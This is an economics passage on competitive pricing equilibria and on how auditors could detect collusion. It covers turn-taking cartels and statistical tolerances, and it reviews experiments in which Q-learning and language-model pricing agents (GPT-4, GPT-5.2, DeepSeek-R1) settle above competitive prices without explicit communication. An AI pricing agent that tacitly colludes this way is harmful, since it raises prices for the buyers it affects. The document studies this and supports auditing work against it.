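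The bound follows from the seller's decision not to cut its price. If k buyers purchase an item, the seller could win one more by lowering its price to what the next buyer would pay. Since it doesn't, that buyer's value for the item is at most 1/(k + 1) of the seller's current revenue. The buyer after that values it at no more than 1/(k + 2) of the revenue, and so on. The value lost by not selling to these buyers is therefore at most the revenue times a harmonic sum.

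The worst case is a single seller whose buyers value its item at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/m. The seller earns 1 whether it charges 1 and serves one buyer or charges 1/m and serves all m. Both prices are equilibria, and with a hundred buyers the higher price is a hundred times the lower.

### Markets where no fixed prices are stable

When the clearing condition fails, there may be no pure equilibrium at all. Borodin and Rakheja give an example with two items, two copies of each and no costs. Buyer 1 values the items at 200 and 210 but both together at only 220, so it gains little from buying a second item. Buyer 2 is additive and values them at 70 and 50. The sellers undercut each other to win buyer 1, until seller 1 would earn more by giving up on buyer 1 and charging buyer 2 the full 70. Seller 2 can then raise its price, which makes undercutting attractive again. At any prices, some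 seller can gain at least 5 by changing its price.

*Bertrand Networks* (Babaioff, Lucier and Nisan, 2013), a study of markets in which each buyer can reach only some of the sellers, describes an even simpler market. Sellers A and B have no costs, and there are two buyers, each willing to pay up to 1. One buyer will only buy from A, perhaps because it has never heard of B. The other is a shopper who buys from whichever seller is cheaper.

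No pair of fixed prices is stable. If A charges 1, B will charge slightly less and take the shopper. A could undercut B in turn, but it will never go below 0.50, because selling to both buyers at that price brings in 1, which A can always earn from its captive buyer alone. Once prices get that low, A returns to 1, and B then has reason to raise its price too. Prices may cycle in this way, but an equilibrium exists if the sellers choose their prices at random.

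To find it, note that each seller must earn the same profit at every price it might use, or it would drop the less profitable ones. A's profit has to be 1. At a price of p, it sells to the captive for certain and to the shopper if B charges more, so

p × (1 + probability that B charges more than p) = 1.

B can secure 0.50 by charging just under A's lowest price, and it sells only when A charges more, so

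p × (probability that A charges more than p) = 0.50.

For any price p between 0.50 and 1, the probability that B charges more than p is therefore 1/p − 1, and the probability that A does is 1/(2p). As p approaches 1, B's probability falls to zero, but A's falls only to one half. So A charges exactly 1 half the time and draws a lower price otherwise, while B charges less than 1 with probability one.

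| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average price | (1 + ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.85 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Chance of charging exactly 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Average profit | 1 | 0.50 |

The shopper pays about 0.65 on average, because it always takes the lower price. If the sellers colluded, both could charge 1 and earn 2 in total instead of 1.50.

In this market the competitive benchmark is a pair of probability distributions, one for each seller's price. An auditor learns nothing from seeing A charge 1 in a given week, because A would do so in half of all weeks under competition. Seeing both sellers charge more than 0.90 is more informative, since competing sellers do so in only about 6% of weeks. Average competitive prices are also well above the sellers' cost of zero, purely because one buyer does not shop around.

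The same pattern holds in larger networks of sellers, according to *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks* (2026). If no seller in a connected group has captive buyers, every seller in the group earns nothing in equilibrium. If even one seller has captive buyers, all of them earn a profit, including those several links away from that seller. Within any range of prices where the same sellers are active, each seller's price distribution can take the form x + y/p for some constants x and y, as it does for A and B.

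### One copy of each item

The problem is harder when items are scarce, as with hotel rooms or second-hand goods. If each seller has only one copy, buyers compete with each other, and it matters who is served first.

Borodin and Rakheja give an example with two sellers and no costs. Buyer 1 values each item at 16 and both together at 32. Buyer 2 values either item alone at 30 and both together at 45. Buyer 1 chooses first, and buyer 2 then chooses from what is left.

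- If buyer 1 gets both items, neither can cost more than 16, so a seller could raise its price to 30 and sell to buyer 2 instead.
- If they get one each, the seller serving buyer 2 must be charging between 16 and 30. When that price is above 23, the other seller can raise its own price from 16 or less to 23 and take buyer 2 away. When it is 23 or less, the seller serving buyer 2 can simply raise it to 30.
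- Buyer 2 cannot get both, because it would pay at most 15 for each alongside the other, and buyer 1 would already have taken them at that price.

In every case, some seller can gain 7 or more, so not even a useful approximate equilibrium exists. But if buyer 2 chose first, prices of 16 and 16 would be stable. More generally, Borodin and Rakheja prove that an approximate equilibrium exists when only one buyer is not additive, provided that this buyer has priority and breaks ties consistently. An auditor of such a market would have to know the order in which the platform serves its customers.

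When a seller has a single copy of an item, its cost has the same effect as an extra buyer who will pay at most that cost for the item. The earlier market in which a and b had to share 0.30 therefore has an equivalent with two buyers and no costs, so equilibrium prices for scarce items need not be unique either. If an equilibrium exists, every item sells, as long as each has a positive marginal contribution for some buyer.

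### Sellers with several items and buyers on a budget

Lev and colleagues built a one-buyer market that has no pure equilibrium. Vendor 1 owns items a and b, and vendor 2 owns c and d. Each item sells at its marginal contribution to the set on offer. Suppose the vendors start by offering only a and c.

1. Vendor 2 adds d, which raises its revenue from 2.2 to 2.3.
2. Vendor 1 replaces a with b, and earns 2.5 instead of 2.4.
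3. Vendor 2 withdraws d, and goes from 2.7 to 2.8.
4. Vendor 1 brings back a in place of b, and goes from 2.5 to 2.6.

They are now back where they started. Each gain is only about 4%, so a pricing agent with any inertia might well stay put. But a vendor that withdraws a product can be reacting to its rival's product range rather than helping to restrict supply.

The problem does not arise when products fall into separate categories and the buyer wants at most one from each, such as one television and one printer. Lev and colleagues prove that an equilibrium then always exists and is efficient. In each category, the vendor with the best product charges the difference between that product's value and the value of the best product from any other vendor. For example, if vendors have no costs, and the best television is worth 500 to the buyer while the best one from another vendor is worth 450,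 the price is 50.

A limited budget lowers the equilibrium prices. *Budgetary Effects on Pricing Equilibrium in Online Markets* (Borodin, Lev and Strangway, 2015) considers a single buyer who cannot afford to pay every seller its marginal contribution. In a market-clearing equilibrium, the prices then add up to the whole budget, and each seller's price is below its marginal contribution by the same amount. In the three-file market, the contributions of 5, 3 and 2 add up to 10. If the advertiser has only 7 to spend and the agencies know it, each agency has to charge 1 less than its contribution, so the prices are 4, 2 and 1. If an agency asked for more, the advertiser would drop it.

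With a budget of 4, each agency would have to give up 2, leaving agency 3 with nothing, so the market clears only if the budget is above 4. The rule can fail with just two sellers. If two unrelated items are worth 2 and 0.50 and the budget is 1, the first seller takes the entire budget and the second sells nothing. Without a budget, both would sell at full value.

With a single additive buyer, Borodin and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium always exists, and that it is unique if the market clears. With two additive buyers, only one of whom has a budget, Borodin and Rakheja find no single pricing formula. For n sellers, they must check n + 2 candidate price lists one by one. In *Competitive and revenue-optimal pricing with budgets*, Finster, Goldberg and Lock (2025) note that when buyers of divisible goods have budgets, Walrasian prices need not maximize the total value that buyers receive.

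The table covers submodular buyers throughout, and "contribution" is short for marginal contribution.

| Market | Does a pure equilibrium exist? | Is it unique? | Does it clear the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, no costs | Yes | Yes, except for the prices of sellers who earn nothing | Yes, if every contribution is positive |
| One buyer, with costs | Yes, at least approximately | Not always | Only if every contribution covers its cost |
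| m buyers, m copies, clearing condition holds | Yes | Guaranteed if at most one buyer is not additive and no seller is exactly indifferent | One equilibrium does, but others may not |
| m buyers, m copies, clearing condition fails | Not always | Not always | No |
| Several buyers, one copy of each item, no costs | Not always | Not always | Yes, whenever an equilibrium exists and each item has a positive contribution for some buyer |
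| One buyer, several items per seller, no costs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| One additive buyer with a tight budget, no costs | Yes | Yes, if the market clears | Only if the budget is large enough |

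## How could the equilibrium be turned into a test?

With one buyer, or with several buyers who meet the clearing condition, the theory gives a competitive price for every item. An auditor could use it in five steps:

1. Define the market by listing every item the buyers could use, who owns it and how many copies there are.
2. Estimate each item's marginal contribution for each buyer, and each seller's cost per copy.
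3. Compute the benchmark price. With one buyer, this is the item's marginal contribution. With several, it is the lowest marginal contribution among them. If the contributions don't cover the costs or the clearing condition fails, this formula does not apply.
4. Compare the benchmark with the prices of items that sold, and note any item that went unsold even though its marginal contribution was above its cost.
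5. Flag sellers whose prices exceed the benchmark by more than a tolerance, which the auditor should choose before looking at the prices.

Pricing agents experiment, so the price comparison covers only items that sold. An agency in the three-file market that tries a slightly higher price for a week loses the sale. But if a file sells for more than its marginal contribution, the advertiser must be going without another file, since it would not pay that much to add the file to the other two.

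Defining the market also means checking that the theory fits it. Airline seats and hotel rooms, for example, come in fixed numbers and expire. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi had no formula for the competitive or collusive price of such goods, so they computed both numerically (*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, 2024). The auditor should also record which agents keep meeting each other, because agents in a randomized experiment learned higher prices when they kept the same partner (*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, 2026).

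### What a cartel gains from a single buyer

The comparison is useful only if colluding sellers would charge more than the benchmark. The argument below about when they would is not from the literature, although it builds on a result by Babaioff and colleagues.

Suppose the sellers act as one but still post a separate price for each item, and have no costs. As with a vendor that owns several items, the price of each item i is then what it adds to the set S that they sell:

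v(S) − v(S without i).

Babaioff and colleagues show that a single owner of all the items should sell the set for which these amounts have the largest total, and price the other items too high for anyone to buy. When S is the full set, the amounts are the marginal contributions, which the sellers would have earned anyway. A cartel can therefore gain only by leaving items unsold.

Sometimes a cartel cannot gain anything. In the three-file market, the agencies earn 10 in total under competition. They would also earn 10 by selling only file 1, files 1 and 2, or files 1 and 3, and any other choice would earn less. No two agencies could gain by colluding against the third either. An auditor who knew these values would have little reason to suspect a cartel.

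A quick check can also identify some markets where collusion would be profitable. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a single owner can always earn at least v(N)/Hₙ, where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If the marginal contributions add up to less than that, a cartel is certain to gain. Finding the cartel's best plan is much harder than computing the competitive benchmark, because the number of possible sets doubles with each extra item. Babaioff and colleagues show that the problem is hard even to approximate in general.

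### Taking turns

Suppose two sellers each offer a weekly data feed that costs nothing to supply. Feed 1 alone is worth 10 to the buyer, feed 2 alone is worth 9, and both are worth 12. Last week's feed is useless this week, so the buyer faces the same choice every week.

The marginal contributions are 12 − 9 = 3 for feed 1 and 12 − 10 = 2 for feed 2. The sellers' best joint plan is to sell feed 1 alone at 10. If seller 1 could pay seller 2 to stay away, the two could do this every week. Agents that can only set prices have to share the gains some other way, such as by taking turns.

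| Plan | Price of feed 1 | Price of feed 2 | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Only feed 1 sells | 10 | Out of reach | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only feed 2 sells | Out of reach | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Alternating weeks (average) | 10 when it sells | 9 when it sells | 5 | 4.50 | 0 |

Each seller is tempted to break in during the other's week. When seller 2 charges 9, the buyer keeps nothing, so seller 1 could win the sale by charging just under 10. Suppose that after any such move, both sellers return to the benchmark prices for good. Let δ be a seller's discount factor, meaning that it counts a profit of 1 next week as worth δ today. Seller 1 prefers to wait for its turn if

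10δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of earning 10 every other week, starting next week. The right side is the value of earning 10 now and 3 in every later week. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² and collecting terms gives

7(δ + δ²) ≥ 10,

which holds when δ is at least 0.796. For seller 2, the same steps give 7(δ + δ²) ≥ 9, or a δ of at least 0.739. Taking turns is therefore stable if both discount factors are above about 0.80. A firm that discounts at 10% a year has a weekly discount factor of about 0.998, so it would easily be patient enough.

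The 7 in both conditions is the overlap between the feeds (10 + 9 − 12), and each colluding price exceeds its benchmark by the same amount. More overlap makes the collusion easier to sustain and easier to detect.

An auditor should look for uneven splits and longer turns as well as strict alternation. Both sellers do better than under competition as long as seller 1 has between 30% and 78% of the weeks. Longer turns require more patience, and with four-week turns the required discount factor rises to about 0.89. These calculations show that such an arrangement would be stable, but not that learning agents would find it.

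### Other reasons for unsold items

The signs of turn-taking are that one item sells for far more than its benchmark while another goes unsold, and that the two later swap roles. Cartels that bid for contracts behave in much the same way. The U.S. Department of Justice's training slides on bid rigging list bid rotation, in which competitors take turns winning. They also list "cover" bids, which are intentionally too high, and bid suppression, in which competitors agree not to bid. A seller waiting for its turn in the feed market could similarly post an absurdly high price or post nothing.

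The signs can be missing even when sellers collude. If the two feeds were identical, their marginal contributions would be zero and one feed would go unsold under competition too, so only the price would be evidence of collusion. A cartel that could sell both feeds as a package would charge 12 for the pair and leave neither unsold, although a joint package from rivals would be easy to notice.

Sellers that are not colluding can also produce these signs. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2023) points out that rotation can result from costs under competition. Suppose the two data vendors' servers are full in alternate weeks, so that only one vendor can supply buyers at a time. That vendor has no competitor and charges 10 or 9, so the prices and sales are exactly those of the cartel.

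An auditor with some idea of costs can work out how high the idle seller's cost would have to be to explain the price. Suppose seller 2's cost, c, is between 2 and 9. Seller 2 cannot profitably sell feed 2 alongside feed 1, but the buyer could still switch to feed 2 at a price of c, so seller 1 can charge at most 1 + c. A cost of 4 would explain why feed 2 goes unsold, but seller 1 could then charge at most 5. A price of 10 for feed 1 is competitive only if c is at least 9.

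Kawai and colleagues account for cost differences by looking at auctions with very close winning and losing bids. If cost differences decide who wins, narrow winners and narrow losers should have similar histories, so a persistent pattern in who wins close auctions points to something other than cost. This method is harder to apply to posted prices if the waiting seller sets an absurdly high price, because there may be no close contests.

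Seller 2's exit could be more revealing. In a competitive market, the price of feed 1 would jump from 3 to 10. If the sellers had been taking turns, the price would stay at 10 and seller 1 would start selling every week. If full servers had caused the pattern, seller 1 would still be absent every other week.

### Estimating marginal contributions

In principle, the auditor needs only n + 1 values for each buyer: the value of the full set of n items, and its value without each item in turn. For the three files, these values are 16, 11, 13 and 14. For ten items, the auditor needs 11 values, compared with 1,023 to value every possible bundle. If a seller's cost is above its item's marginal contribution, the auditor needs more values, because the item may still limit the prices of other items as a replacement for them.

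No one observes these values, so the auditor has to infer them from purchases. A buyer that holds all the other items will drop item i once its price rises above its marginal contribution, so the price at which the buyer drops the item equals the value the auditor wants. With a complete record of purchases, the auditor could recover the values exactly. *A characterization of combinatorial demand* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) proves that only one valuation fits what a buyer would purchase at every possible list of prices, provided that having nothing is worth zero and extra items never lower a bundle's value. The paper also cites a result that total demand across buyers is generally enough to recover each buyer's valuation.

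Their work also gives the auditor a way to check whether a buyer's valuation has stayed the same. The auditor takes any two weeks, multiplies the change in each item's price by the change in the quantity the buyer bought, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, no single valuation can explain both weeks. For example, if a buyer switches from feed 1 to feed 2 in a week when only feed 2 became more expensive, its valuation must have changed.

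Real records cover a small number of price lists, and collusion removes the most useful ones. While the feed sellers take turns, the buyer never has both feeds at once. Even if the auditor works out that the feeds are worth 10 and 9 separately, the pair could be worth anything from 10 to 19, so the benchmark for feed 1 could be anywhere from 1 to 10. To find the pair's value, the auditor would need records of purchases from before the collusion began, or an experiment in which the buyer is offered both feeds cheaply.

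Computer scientists have studied how much a learner can infer from fewer observations. *Learning Valuation Functions* (2011) covers submodular valuations and several related classes, and includes a version of the problem in which the learner sees only how buyers respond to prices. It measures success by whether the learner predicts the value of most bundles to within some factor. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (2014) gives efficient methods for a seller to learn a buyer's preferences by varying its prices, but they require values that come in discrete steps, and the paper leaves markets with several different buyers as future work. *Social welfare and profit maximization from revealed preferences* (2017) notes that learning the valuation first is not possible for general concave valuations.

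Stockouts and exits offer a more direct route, because they take an item away and show what buyers do without it. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, analyze such events using the diversion ratio, which is the share of a product's departing customers who switch to a particular alternative. They also discuss a measure of what a product adds for buyers, defined as the value of having it available minus the value of doing without it. In the standard test market, this works out as

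μ × ln(1/(1 − q))

per potential buyer, where q is the product's share of buyers. At the static Nash price with μ at 0.25, each seller has about 47% of the buyers, so losing one product would cost them about 0.16 each. This is what buyers lose after paying for their purchases. To turn it into a loss of value, the auditor has to add back the change in their spending. Even then, it is not the competitive price in that market, where sellers do not try to serve every buyer.

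These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model of demand. From car sales data, Conlon and Mortimer estimated that about 20% of buyers who gave up a particular car because its price rose would buy no car at all. When they left differences in buyers' price sensitivity out of the statistical model, the figure rose to about 89%. In simulated data on breakfast cereal, tripling the assumed number of potential purchases raised the corresponding figure from about 33% to 78%. Errors like these could greatly inflate a product's marginal contribution, because a product whose customers would otherwise buy nothing has no good substitute. Estimates of how each product's sales respond to its own price changed much less, so an auditor who checked only those might not notice the problem.

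Some evidence suggests which way such errors usually go. *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) studied six American hospitals that closed suddenly after an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy. It fitted eight standard demand models to pre-disaster data and compared their predictions with where patients actually went. All eight underestimated the flow of patients to the most popular alternatives. The shortfall grew by 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of patients a hospital received. Allowing patients to differ in how much they disliked travelling improved the predictions by 20 to 25%.

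A model with this bias makes a product look harder to replace than it is. The product's estimated marginal contribution is then too high, and so is the benchmark, which leads the auditor to miss collusion. In an earlier version of the hospital study, Raval and colleagues warned that less accurate models could make merger enforcement more lenient. Closures are imperfect experiments, though. When NYU Langone closed after Sandy, many of its doctors moved to another hospital, and that hospital received far more patients than the models predicted. When a vendor leaves a data market, its staff or sources could likewise move to a rival.

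### Setting the tolerance

Small errors in the value of a bundle can cause large errors in the benchmark, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two much larger numbers. File 3 has a marginal contribution of 16 − 14 = 2. If the auditor's estimates of 16 and 14 could each be 5% too high or too low, the estimated contribution could be anywhere from 15.20 − 14.70 = 0.50 to 16.80 − 13.30 = 3.50, an error of up to 75%. But if both estimates were 5% too high, the contribution would be only 5% too high. Measuring the difference directly, for example from a stockout, is therefore better than estimating the two values separately.

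Random errors lead to a rule for the tolerance. Suppose the estimated value of each bundle has a standard error of 0.50, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The standard error of each marginal contribution is then

√(0.50² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.71.

To limit false alarms to 5% for each seller, the auditor should flag a price only if it is more than 1.645 × 0.71 ≈ 1.16 above the estimated benchmark. If the estimates are right, the thresholds for files 1, 2 and 3 are 6.16, 4.16 and 3.16, so the seller of file 1 can exceed its benchmark by 23% without being flagged, while the seller of file 3 can exceed it by 58%. If file 3 sold for 3, which is 50% above its benchmark, the auditor would miss it about 59% of the time.

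With three sellers to test, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 15%. Raising the tolerance to about 1.50 would bring that down to 5%. Watching the prices for longer would not help, because the error is in the benchmark and is the same every week.

The feed cartel would be much easier to catch because its prices are 7 above their benchmarks. The tolerance would be large enough to hide that gap only if the standard error of each value reached about 3, a quarter of the value of both feeds together.

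The tolerance also has to allow for agents that are competing imperfectly. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, build this into a statistical test that needs only prices and a record of outside shocks to demand. They assume that competing sellers are usually close to a static Nash equilibrium and occasionally far from it, with deviations that follow an exponential distribution. The test has three stages:

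1. The auditor finds the demand curves that make the observed prices look as close to equilibrium as possible.
2. It measures how far each observation still is from equilibrium.
3. It checks whether these deviations fit an exponential distribution, and rejects competition if they do not.

Hespanhol and Aswani simulated two sellers with linear demand and allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm. They ran the test once at each of eight sample sizes, from 10 to 500 observations. The test never flagged the sellers when they competed. When they maximized their joint profit, the test missed the collusion with 10 observations but detected it with 20 or more. With 50 observations, the gap between the actual and expected distributions was 0.30 for the colluding sellers and 0.09 for the competing ones. The threshold for flagging collusion was 0.15.

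The weakness of this approach is that it tests only the shape of the deviations' distribution, because the auditor estimates their average size from the same data. Sellers whose prices were far from equilibrium would pass if their deviations happened to be exponential, and competing agents whose mistakes followed another distribution would fail. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that a rejection does not prove collusion.

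### When there are several buyers

With more than one buyer, a seller may decide on its own to leave copies unsold, as the agency did when it charged 14 and served only one of its two advertisers. An auditor would see a high price and an unsold copy even though no rival was involved.

With several buyers, colluding sellers also no longer need to take turns. Suppose ten buyers each value the first feed at 10, the second at 9 and both together at 12. The benchmark prices are still 3 and 2, and sellers who followed them would earn 30 and 20. If they charged 10 and 9 instead, every buyer would be indifferent between the feeds. If half of the buyers chose each feed, the sellers would earn 50 and 45 every week. The same copies might go unsold each time, so there would be none of the rotation that reveals a cartel facing one buyer.

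These cases differ in how much a seller would have to cut its price to win more customers. The agency charging 14 would have to go down to 6, and its revenue would fall from 14 to 12. The seller of feed 1 could win all ten buyers with a one-cent cut and raise its revenue from 50 to almost 100, so holding its price makes no sense in a single round.

The auditor should therefore check each seller's best price given what its rivals actually charge, as well as comparing prices with the clearing benchmark. The six sellers in the earlier market who charged 100 when the clearing price was 38 would pass this check, since a cut to 48 would have brought each of them only 96. The check requires the auditor to know what an item would add to the bundle each buyer now has, as well as to the full set. The margin for error is also small. If the auditor overestimated the 48 by 5%, it would calculate that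 each seller could earn 100.80 by cutting its price, and would wrongly conclude that all six were holding back.

Random pricing can look like turn-taking too. In the market with one captive buyer and one shopper, competing sellers draw new prices each week, and seller A wins the shopper in a quarter of the weeks. Some alternation is therefore normal, but strict alternation for ten weeks would happen by chance in only about one of every 2,000 ten-week periods. This calculation assumes that each week's prices are independent of the last. Agents that undercut each other in regular cycles would break that assumption without colluding, so the auditor would also have to check whether prices fall step by step before each change of winner or stay high throughout.

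## How far above the competitive price do learning agents settle?

Researchers who run a laboratory market choose the demand formula and the costs, so they know the competitive benchmark exactly and avoid the estimation errors of a real audit. Even so, their results vary widely. Some pairs of agents settle at the static Nash price, many settle between that price and the monopoly price, and a few go far above both.

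### The standard market and the collusion index

Most of the experiments use the logit test market of Calvano and colleagues, with a cost of 1 and μ = 0.25. Each extra seller adds a term to the denominator of the demand formula. A seller that charges p and attracts a share q of the buyers earns (p − 1)q per potential buyer.

A seller that raises its price slightly earns more from each of its q buyers. But it also loses buyers at a rate of q(1 − q)/μ, and a margin of p − 1 with each of them. The two effects balance when

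p − 1 = μ/(1 − q),

which gives a static Nash price of 1.473, with 47% of the buyers going to each seller. A single owner of both products has less to lose from a price rise, because many of the departing buyers switch to its other product. Its condition is p − 1 = μ/(1 − 2q), and its price is 1.925. At that price 27% of buyers purchase nothing, compared with 6% at the Nash price.

Calvano and colleagues summarize an outcome with the collusion index:

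(actual profit − static Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − static Nash profit).

| Price both sellers charge | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (static Nash) | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.699 (midpoint) | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.91 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.30 | 0.244 | 0.19 |

A price midway between the Nash and monopoly prices gives an index of about 0.7, not 0.50, because profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and levels off near the monopoly price. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) uses the midpoint in a simplified version of the market and puts its index at 0.70. The index falls once prices pass the monopoly level, so two sellers charging 2.30 have the same index as two charging about 1.525, although buyers pay 50% more at 2.30.

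### Why this market has no market-clearing equilibrium

Each buyer in the logit market wants only one unit, so a set of products is worth as much to a buyer as their favourite product in it. This valuation is submodular. Suppose one buyer values product 1 at 2.30 and product 2 at 2.10, while another values them the other way round. When product 2 is already available, product 1 has a marginal contribution of 0.20 for the first buyer and zero for the second. The figures are reversed for product 2 when product 1 is already available.

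Under Borodin and Rakheja's condition, a market-clearing equilibrium requires each item's lowest marginal contribution to cover its cost. Here the lowest contribution is zero and the cost is 1, so no such equilibrium exists. This would hold even if production were free, because a seller would have to give its product away to reach everyone and could earn more by charging 0.20 to the buyer who prefers it. The condition fails by a wide margin, since with the usual parameters product 1's marginal contribution reaches its cost for fewer than 2% of buyers.

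This argument applies Borodin and Rakheja's theorem to the test market and does not come from the literature. The experiments measure agents against the static Nash price. That price exists in this market because a static Nash equilibrium does not require every copy to sell. The marginal-contribution formula cannot give this price, so the researcher has to solve for it from the demand curve.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

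The agents in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states, so each agent keeps a table of 3,375 estimates. After charging p in state s, earning a profit of π and arriving in state s′, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × largest Q(s′, p′)]

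The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and δ is the discount factor. The agent mostly tries prices at random at first, then increasingly charges whichever price has the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once the preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that this took around 1.5 million rounds. A seller that changed its price once a minute would need almost three years to complete that many rounds.

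To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price, then let both agents respond according to their tables. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over several rounds. This looks like a brief price war, though later work disputes that retaliation explains the high prices. In the simulations of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the price of around 1.78 corresponds to an index of about 0.87.

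Collusive prices depend on the two agents having learned together. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired trained agents with agents they had not trained with, collusion broke down. Luo and colleagues describe earlier studies in which collusion returned after roughly 40,000 more rounds, which is a long time for most sellers.

Luo and colleagues also asked whether sellers would choose collusive agents. Each seller picks a type of pretrained agent and a rule for updating it, then faces a rival that has made its own choice. They tested Q-learning, language models and UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried. When the sellers had equal costs, each kind of agent had at least one equilibrium of these choices with a collusive outcome. Unequal costs and shorter periods of play each greatly reduced collusion among Q-learning agents. A threat to retaliate is credible only if the agent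 would have reason to carry it out, and Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between the pretrained partners.

### Language models in the same market

Language models are already trained, so they need far fewer rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 in the logit market for 300 rounds. Each agent was given the prices from the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. It was told to maximize long-run profit but was not given the demand formula, and it could communicate with its rival only through prices.

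Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the static Nash level under both versions, but they were higher under the profit-focused one, sometimes above the monopoly level. Under the undercutting version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.689, and average profit gives an index of about 0.55.

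In a separate test, Fish and colleagues changed the second version to tell the agents that earlier profit is better than later profit. The average price over 12 runs was almost the same, at 1.685, although economic theory predicts that less patient sellers find collusion harder to sustain.

A February 2026 repeat of the profit-focused experiment used GPT-5.2, again with 21 runs. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but the index calculated from average profit was only 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the index would have been 0.89, so prices must have differed a good deal between runs, rounds or sellers. These agents would seem much more successful at colluding to an auditor who looked at average prices than to one who looked at profits.

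The agents' written plans offer a clue about why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because such sentences were rare, Fish and colleagues tested their effect directly. They rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. Both changes are less than a fifth of the gap between 1.689 and the Nash price, although each came from a single sentence in a single round.

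Fish and colleagues also measured how agents reacted to each other's prices after the first 100 rounds. Under the profit-focused instructions, when one agent charged 0.10 less, the other typically charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and the effect then faded. They interpret this as consistent with rewards and punishments.

However, the average reaction is too mild to deter undercutting, according to a rough calculation. A seller that dropped its price from 1.80 to 1.61 for one round would gain 0.037, then lose about 0.020 in total while its rival's price dipped and recovered. The calculation assumes that the average reaction also holds for a cut as large as 0.19. The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rivals would not have started.

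In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a small replication study for the consultancy Keystone, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues gave the profit-focused instructions to two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. They ran each model eight times for 3,000 rounds. Prices fell towards the competitive (static Nash) level, although GPT-4o sometimes failed to settle there.

Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more capable models compete more effectively. The later results with GPT-5.2 count against that explanation. The length of the runs could also matter. In the Keystone study, o3-mini took 500 to 700 rounds to reach the Nash price, whereas Fish and colleagues stopped after 300. Some of the high prices in short experiments may be temporary, and an auditor could mistake similar temporary prices for lasting ones in a market where the agents are new.

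### Patience, information and the number of sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the sellers differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-source reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and ran each set-up 10 times for up to 1,000 rounds, ending a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

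Two agents told to value future profits charged 1.80 on average, 22% above the static Nash price. Two told to consider only the current round charged 1.47 on average, almost exactly the Nash price. Neither pair knew the demand formula, so the second pair's result shows that a language model could reach the benchmark by learning from its own sales.

Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced the average price to 1.62, 10% above the Nash price. When both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58, or 7% above. These percentages understate how much the remaining markups raise profit. If both sellers charged the average price, the index would be about 0.91 for the patient pair, 0.49 for the pair with different horizons and 0.36 for the pair with different information.

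A difference in model size had little effect on price. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.78, though they took 458 rounds to meet the stopping rule instead of 195. A language model facing a Q-learning agent never met the stopping rule. After 1,000 rounds, the lower of their two prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning.

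Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of sellers but compared every result with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison understates the markup in markets with more sellers. Solving the logit market for each number of sellers gives different results.

| Sellers | Static Nash price | Monopoly price | Price the agents reached | Markup over 1.47 | Markup over the correct Nash price |
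|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

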